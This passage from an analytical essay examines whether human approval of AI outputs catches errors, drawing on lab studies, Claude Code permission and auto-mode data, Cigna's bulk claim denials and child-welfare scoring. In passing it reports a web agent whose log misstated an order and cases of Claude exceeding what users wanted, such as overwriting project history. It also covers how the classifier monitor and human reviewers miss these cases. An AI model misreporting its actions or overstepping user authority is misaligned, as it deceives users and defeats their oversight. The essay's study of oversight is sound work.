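Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer is probably the best-known proposal. Mitchell and colleagues connect it to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening study, radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. If the software's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even when no radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, with an uncertainty range from no difference to 9 per cent more. The study shows that independent reading can work in a real clinic, but it did not compare readers who saw the AI's answer first with readers who saw it later, so the 4 per cent does not measure the effect of judging first.

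The bank could use the same method. The officer would decide from the applicant's file alone, and the software would compare her decision with its own and send only the disagreements to a colleague. But she would have to do the full work on every case, which the bank bought the system to avoid.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explaining an AI's decision doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust wrong recommendations more. It also reports that people defer more to the AI when its output is hard to check. An explanation gives the approver little help if it takes as long to verify as the output itself, even if it sounds sensible.

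Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined this problem with an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company supervised the agent using a detailed list of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the person and agent together got it wrong in ten of 12 attempts. On another task, the agent's log recorded three items in an online food order when the basket held only two, and the participant read the log and believed it.

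The researchers then tried three other displays with 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of what the task required. Those who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent had taken a reasonable approach. Seeing "the applicant's debts must be current" beside the evidence seems more useful to an approver than seeing the twelve steps the system took to calculate them.

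A final study of 12 people tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely results vary). Their accuracy hardly changed, with a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer, by 0.85. A bank that measured only speed would have counted the display as a success. These estimates are rough because the study had so few participants.

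Reducing the approver's workload did not help in Yan's experiment. People who decided on all 18 actions took 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. Those who received only the ten actions that the AI model referred to them took 120 seconds, or 12 seconds per action, but they blocked 54 per cent of the overreach, slightly less than the first group. Perhaps they assumed that anything serious would already have been stopped. Eighteen quick decisions are too few to exhaust anyone, so the result is weak evidence about an officer with two hundred letters in her queue.

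The time people choose to spend is a better predictor, as the programming experiment shows, but it isn't clear that forcing them to spend longer would have the same effect. When someone keeps looking because they suspect an error, the suspicion causes the delay, and making everyone wait ten minutes would not make them suspicious.

Warnings seem to help only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after allowing for task difficulty, but the one-in-11 figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, one success by the agent was enough to make people less careful again. That would be a problem for the bank, whose officer may see twenty correct letters between wrong ones.

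The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Their confidence hardly changed, so they got better at finding errors but not much better at knowing when they had missed one. Every participant received feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

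Errors are also much more common in these experiments than in most systems that people would trust. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, and four of the six programming tasks contained a defect. Suppose the people who reviewed every action kept the same two error rates, but only ten in 1,000 actions were overreach. They would block about six of those ten and reject about 58 of the 990 necessary actions, so roughly nine in ten of their rejections would be mistakes. An approver would soon notice that her objections were usually wrong and might stop making them, which would lower her false rejection rate but probably also her catch rate.

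### Beyond the laboratory

People may take more care when researchers are watching, but they also have less at stake in a laboratory. Yan's agent had no access to real accounts, so nobody lost files or money by clicking "allow". The Pakistani doctors worked with invented patients, so their experiment can't show whether a doctor who could be responsible for a death would check more carefully or would follow the AI because doing so is easier to defend afterwards.

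Laboratory experiments can also make approvers look worse than they are. A credit officer who doubts a letter can call the applicant or ask a colleague, and after a year she knows which kinds of payslip the system misreads. Participants using an unfamiliar agent for the first time have neither those ways to check nor that experience. Yan's experiment took about 11 minutes on average, and the programmers had only six tasks. None of these experiments followed the same approvers for months, so they cannot show whether approvers gradually lose skill.

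MASAI shows that researchers can test a new arrangement on real cases over a long period. A bank could run a similar test by randomly assigning applications to different kinds of review and thoroughly investigating a sample from each group, including approved loans.

Researchers need roughly 100 wrong letters to estimate an officer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. If one letter in 100 is wrong, she has to review 10,000 letters, which at ten minutes each is nearly a full year's work. Planting extra errors would make the test much shorter, but errors would then be more common than in her normal work, and she might start looking for them.

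## What records of real approvals show

A bank that doesn't have a year to run an experiment can still use its approval log. If the software records when each draft opens on the officer's screen and what she does with it, the bank can calculate how long she takes and what share of drafts she accepts, edits and rejects. If the bank also includes a few letters it knows are wrong, it can estimate how many errors she catches.

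*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes using this evidence to classify AI agents into tiers of autonomy from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees which record or account it will affect. For example, a loan agent checks an applicant's credit and income, fills in the application, and pauses for approval before each write to the bank's systems. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a hazard the firm has defined.

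An agent qualifies for T2 only if the software has an approval step and the log shows that reviewers take time, sometimes edit what the agent proposes and sometimes reject it. If they accept everything by reflex, the agent belongs in T3, whatever the settings. The proposal suggests planting errors in the form of harmless but materially wrong actions, which the firm intercepts before they take effect.

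If reviewers rubber-stamp an agent's actions, reclassifying it as T3 describes their oversight accurately but may overstate the agent's safeguards. A proper T3 agent has triggers that make it stop and ask, but an agent built for T2 may have none because its designers expected a person to look at every action.

### Why an approval rate proves little

Suppose the bank's system drafts 1,000 letters and 50 of them are wrong. One officer rejects exactly those 50, while another rejects 50 letters at random. Both approve 95 per cent of the letters, but on average the second officer releases 47 or 48 wrong letters and rejects about as many correct ones.

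The rate becomes more useful once the bank has a separate estimate of how many drafts are wrong. If *R* is the share of drafts that the officer rejects or corrects and *p* is the share that are wrong, she catches at most *R*/*p* of the errors, even if every objection is right. An officer who objects to 3 per cent of drafts when 5 per cent are wrong misses at least two errors in five. If she objects to 3 per cent when only 1 per cent are wrong, she could be catching all of the errors or none.

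Average review times can hide as much as approval rates do. An officer who spends ten minutes on one letter and two seconds on each of the next 29 averages about 22 seconds, the same as a colleague who spends 22 seconds on every letter. The share of drafts edited is also ambiguous unless the log records the changes, because moving a comma and removing a repaid debt both count as edits.

### Permission requests from a coding agent

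The largest recent set of figures on real approvals comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent.

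Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also accept nearly all of them. Better evidence that users approve out of habit is that they rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, but only 3 per cent of requests for single actions. The comparison is imperfect because users may reject a plan when they prefer a different approach, even if they haven't found an error. Still, it shows that users of the same product reject requests much more often when they can readily judge what they are asked to approve.

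Concentrating on the plan is risky too, because if the agent departs from it, the only remaining check is the many small requests that users tend to accept. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Many users had also stopped receiving some of those requests. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule letting certain commands run without asking. About 62 per cent had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer. According to The Decoder, new users ran about 20 per cent of their sessions entirely on automatic approval, and experienced users did so more often. The 97 per cent therefore excludes everything that users had exempted from review.

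Anthropic responded by having another AI model do most of the approving. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced "auto mode" as a preview in March. In this mode, a classifier checks actions that could do real damage before they run, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

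In auto mode, the user no longer approves most actions. The actions get their authority from the user's earlier choice to turn that mode on, much as the wing-spar program got its authority from a rule about automatic checks.

To compare the two arrangements, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

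| Who blocked the dangerous command | Number of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 |
| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped by itself. The share the testers blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A similar decline would be a concern for a bank whose officer has two hundred letters to review.

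These testers were probably less careful than a programmer working on her own code would be, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the kind of work they were doing, and because an AI model graded the harm.

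Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because an agent that interrupts less can do more work, but it has also published less favourable ones. In an earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

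Auto mode improves on approval by users who click without reading. Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The figures are a strong argument against asking for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. They don't show how well the same users would review a few important decisions, although Yan's participants did no better when fewer requests reached them.

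### Bulk denials at Cigna

In many American states, a health insurer may reject a claim on medical grounds only after one of its doctors has reviewed it. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were signing these denials in bulk. A Cigna list called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") set out the tests and treatments the company accepted for each condition. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and doctors rejected them in batches without opening the patients' files.

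Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the company's internal records. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each claim. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the time Cigna's doctors spent on each denial is nearly enough to show that they didn't use judgment, though time alone rarely settles that question. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

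Muney also defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, some of them for care that could harm the patient. He said that reviewing each one would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said the system was meant to pay for routine tests faster and that, because the review took place after treatment, nobody lost care.

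The published records don't show how many denials were wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency that the test was meant to find. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals would be little evidence that the other denials were right.

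Appeals can also make denials seem wrong more often than they are. ProPublica later reported on a letter to Cigna from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, who feared that patients were paying for care their insurance should cover and cited a reversal rate of about 80 per cent. That figure came from requests for approval before treatment, so it can't be applied to PxDx denials. People who appeal also probably have stronger cases than people who don't.

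Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd narrowed the case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had submitted evidence that it never used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and those three had no evidence to the contrary. The other three could continue to argue that Cigna had broken the terms of their insurance plans, which promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. They could also argue that Cigna had violated a California law that allows only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity.

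Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, because PxDx let them approve or deny each claim. As Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Drozd rejected this reading of the plans, writing that they did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could not even oversee the algorithm. His reasoning is close to the view that approval counts only if the person used judgment, although he based it on the wording of the plans and the statute. He had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the doctors did.

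In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The label matters little here, because a fixed list and an advanced AI model raise the same question about a doctor's approval if the doctor signs whatever the system produces.

The case has not reached trial, which the court had scheduled for 30 November 2027. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Those documents would be most useful if they showed how often a doctor looked at a flagged claim and declined to deny it. Under the schedule both sides proposed, they would argue until March 2027 about whether the plaintiffs may represent a larger class of patients. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

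### Wrong scores in child-welfare screening

De-Arteaga and colleagues' *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the evaluation of a child-welfare tool that Green mentions, gives a more favorable picture of human reviewers. It studied workers who handle calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which need further investigation. The tool gives them a risk score for each call. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some incorrect scores, and the workers were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases.

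The fault created something like a planted-error test in a real workplace. Workers were making consequential decisions about real families, and the researchers could identify the incorrect scores without inventing any.

The tool was miscalculating information about families' past contact with child welfare, but the workers could still see the correct information in the data system. Cigna's doctors, as ProPublica describes their work, did not use this kind of advantage. The workers also decided for themselves whether a call needed investigation, with the score as one aid. A credit officer who has the applicant's file open and must reach her own decision is in a similar position.

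Workers who departed from a wrong score didn't necessarily make the right decision, since a child may be in danger even when a correctly calculated score is low. They also didn't discover the fault, even though they resisted individual scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have detected it if they had received more information. The workers' failure to find it supports having someone supervise the whole system even when the people handling individual cases do well.

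### A claim of approval without a record

Suppose an AI system helps an air force strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and a spokesman says a human made the final decision on each one. Without a record of those decisions, a reader could learn little about them from his statement.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which is the most time a single person approving them all could have spent on each. Forty people working in parallel around the clock could have spent nearly an hour on each, and more if the review began before that day. Without knowing how many approvers there were, how long each had and what they could see, outsiders can't tell whether the final decision gave them a real chance to notice that the intelligence on a target was out of date.

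### What organisations say about their own checks

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the likely effects of the regulator's draft guidance, cites government research on UK organisations that use AI. Eighty-four per cent said they check automated outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight.

These answers could all be honest and still reveal little about whether anyone catches errors. A programmer who accepts 97 per cent of an agent's requests can truthfully say that she checks what it does. Cigna could have said that a doctor signed every denial. The employers in the ICO's hiring study believed they had meaningful human involvement until the regulator asked how managers treated low-scoring candidates.

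The percentages are shares of organisations, not of outputs. A firm that sends a million automated letters a year counts the same as one that sends ten, so the share of outputs that anyone checks could be far below 84 per cent. A firm could also answer yes if it checks only a small sample, or checks letters a week after sending them. "Significant" may mean ten minutes per case to one manager and ten seconds to another. The manager who answers the survey may never have done the checking.

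Statistics on automated decisions also depend on how organisations classify their own systems. Only 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", because in law a decision is automated only if no person is meaningfully involved. A firm whose staff approve thousands of outputs by reflex may therefore report no automated decisions, even though the regulator's standard would count them as automated.

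A survey could get more accurate answers by asking for numbers from the log, such as how many of the last 1,000 outputs someone rejected or corrected before release, how long the typical review took, and how many known errors the reviewers caught when the organisation last tested them.
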